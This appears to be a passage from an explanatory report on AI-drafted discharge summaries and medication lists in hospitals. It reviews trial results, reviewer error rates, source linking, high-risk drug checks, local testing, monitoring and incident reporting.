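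The best evidence for models comes from a trial at five London hospitals. GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive general model, drafted discharge summaries for about half of 1,294 past hospital stays, and researchers used the summaries doctors had originally written for the rest. Twelve doctors assessed the summaries without knowing whether the model or a doctor had written them, according to Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*. The harm ratings below come from Yesil (2026), *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*.

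| Result | Model's drafts | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to sign with minor changes at most | 92% | 70% |
| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm, clinical summary | 26.2% | 45.1% |
| Scored 3 or higher for potential harm, plan and requested actions | 26.8% | 51.5% |

This is a strong result because the model's drafts, uncorrected by doctors, did better than the summaries doctors had written for real patients. The doctors presumably wrote theirs in a hurry, but hospitals normally produce discharge summaries that way.

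The London study provides much less evidence about medicines. In the team's earlier development study, *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, the system wrote only the clinical summary and the plan, and the London results have no separate score for drugs or doses. More than a quarter of the model's drafts had a harm score of 3 or higher.

Doctors did better than the model at a Dutch academic hospital. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports on 292 pairs of summaries from April 2025, which eight clinicians rated without knowing whether a physician or the model had written them. Both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. The Dutch physicians' median completeness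 score was 5 out of 5, so the model had little room to improve on them, whereas almost a third of the London doctors' summaries needed more than minor changes.

Editing can improve a draft or make it worse. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) describes a small randomised trial with 17 doctors in Kyoto and six invented eye patients. Drafts that doctors had edited scored higher in most respects than documents they wrote from scratch, and the unedited drafts scored lowest. JUCM reports that in the South Korean study, edited notes also beat handwritten ones on completeness (4.23 against 4.03 out of 5), but the unedited drafts scored 4.34, so the doctors removed some useful details along with the errors.

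A hospital comparing a model with its current process for medication lists should use the share of entries still wrong after review. If a model gets 3% of entries wrong and reviewers catch a third of those, 2% remain wrong. That would be an improvement if the hospital's staff get 5% wrong by hand, but worse if its pharmacists get only 1% wrong. The comparison should also weight errors by harm.

### Links to the source text

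After its study, NYU Langone linked every fact in a summary to the note it came from. This is sound reasoning because links make the output easier to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer to a computer more when its output is harder to check. Liu and colleagues also linked each alert to its evidence and had good results, but they did not test the alerts without links.

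Links from the medication list to the source record would work best for catching invented entries and wrong statuses. They could also help clinicians catch wrongly expanded abbreviations if the screen showed the original abbreviation beside the full term. They don't help with omissions, because a drug missing from the list has no link to click.

### Extra checks for high-risk drugs

Reviewers have limited attention, so it makes sense to give more of it to anticoagulants, insulin, opioids and methotrexate than to vitamins. None of the studies above tested this directly. The argument for it is that some errors can cause much more harm than others. In Singapore, the panel rated about a third of the errors as potentially serious and 15% as minor or harmless.

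A check for omissions has to start from the record instead of the model's list. Ordinary code could search the notes for every anticoagulant name and show a pharmacist each mention beside the list's entry for that drug, or beside a blank if there was none. The search would miss misspelled names and vague terms such as "blood thinner", but it would not depend on the model having found the drug.

Software can also reduce reviewers' work by leaving gaps unfilled, as MEDIC does, or by sending them the names on which rules and a model disagree. *From model failure to system harm* also mentions withholding some of a system's recommendations so that clinicians have to think for themselves.

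### Local tests and monitoring

The London and Dutch results differ too much for a third hospital to predict its own results from either. Fei and colleagues found the same problem when they compared clinics.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes one way to run a local test. In a two-month pilot in 2024, 31 physicians used an AI tool to draft 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, hallucinations, wrongly included details and bias. They scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if uncorrected. This takes little work, but physicians can only report the errors they see. To measure what its reviewers miss, a hospital would have to give them drafts that were made from old records and contain known errors, including omitted drugs and stopped drugs listed as current. With about 100 such errors, it could estimate the share that reviewers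 catch to within ten percentage points.

The hospital should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, because newer versions are not always better, as Yu and colleagues found with patients' doses. The output can also vary without a known update. When Bodanki and colleagues compared 385 pairs of repeated summaries from the Epic tool, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning.

Users' complaints are not enough for routine monitoring. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describes an assistant that a European university hospital piloted with 28 physicians and then opened to all staff. Over five months, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, but they gave less feedback than the pilot users had. Yuksel concludes that hospitals also need automated monitoring.

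Counting edits is a poor substitute for comparing signed documents with the source record. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* found that clinicians often correct details such as names and medication doses, which is useful for finding a tool's common errors. But the paediatric doctors edited 83% of their drafts and still signed 16 wrong expansions, which only a comparison with the source record would have found.

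### Incident reports

Hospitals have long reported medication errors to national programmes, but there has been little comparable reporting for AI. Zhang and colleagues found that papers on AI in pharmacy discussed possible risks to patients rather than actual cases of harm.

ECRI (2026), a patient-safety nonprofit, announced in August that its Problem Reporting Network would also collect and investigate AI errors in patient care. It had begun receiving reports by November, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also has a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time, though its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable.

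Reports like these can reveal a pattern that no single hospital would recognise, such as a tool repeatedly misreading the same abbreviation. They can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported. Omissions are probably the most underreported, since someone has to notice that a drug is missing before they can report it.

Schabacker also questioned how much a nominal human review protects patients if the hospital never audits what reviewers catch. He advised hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. For a medication-list tool, that means naming who can switch it off outside working hours and who will recheck the lists it has already produced.
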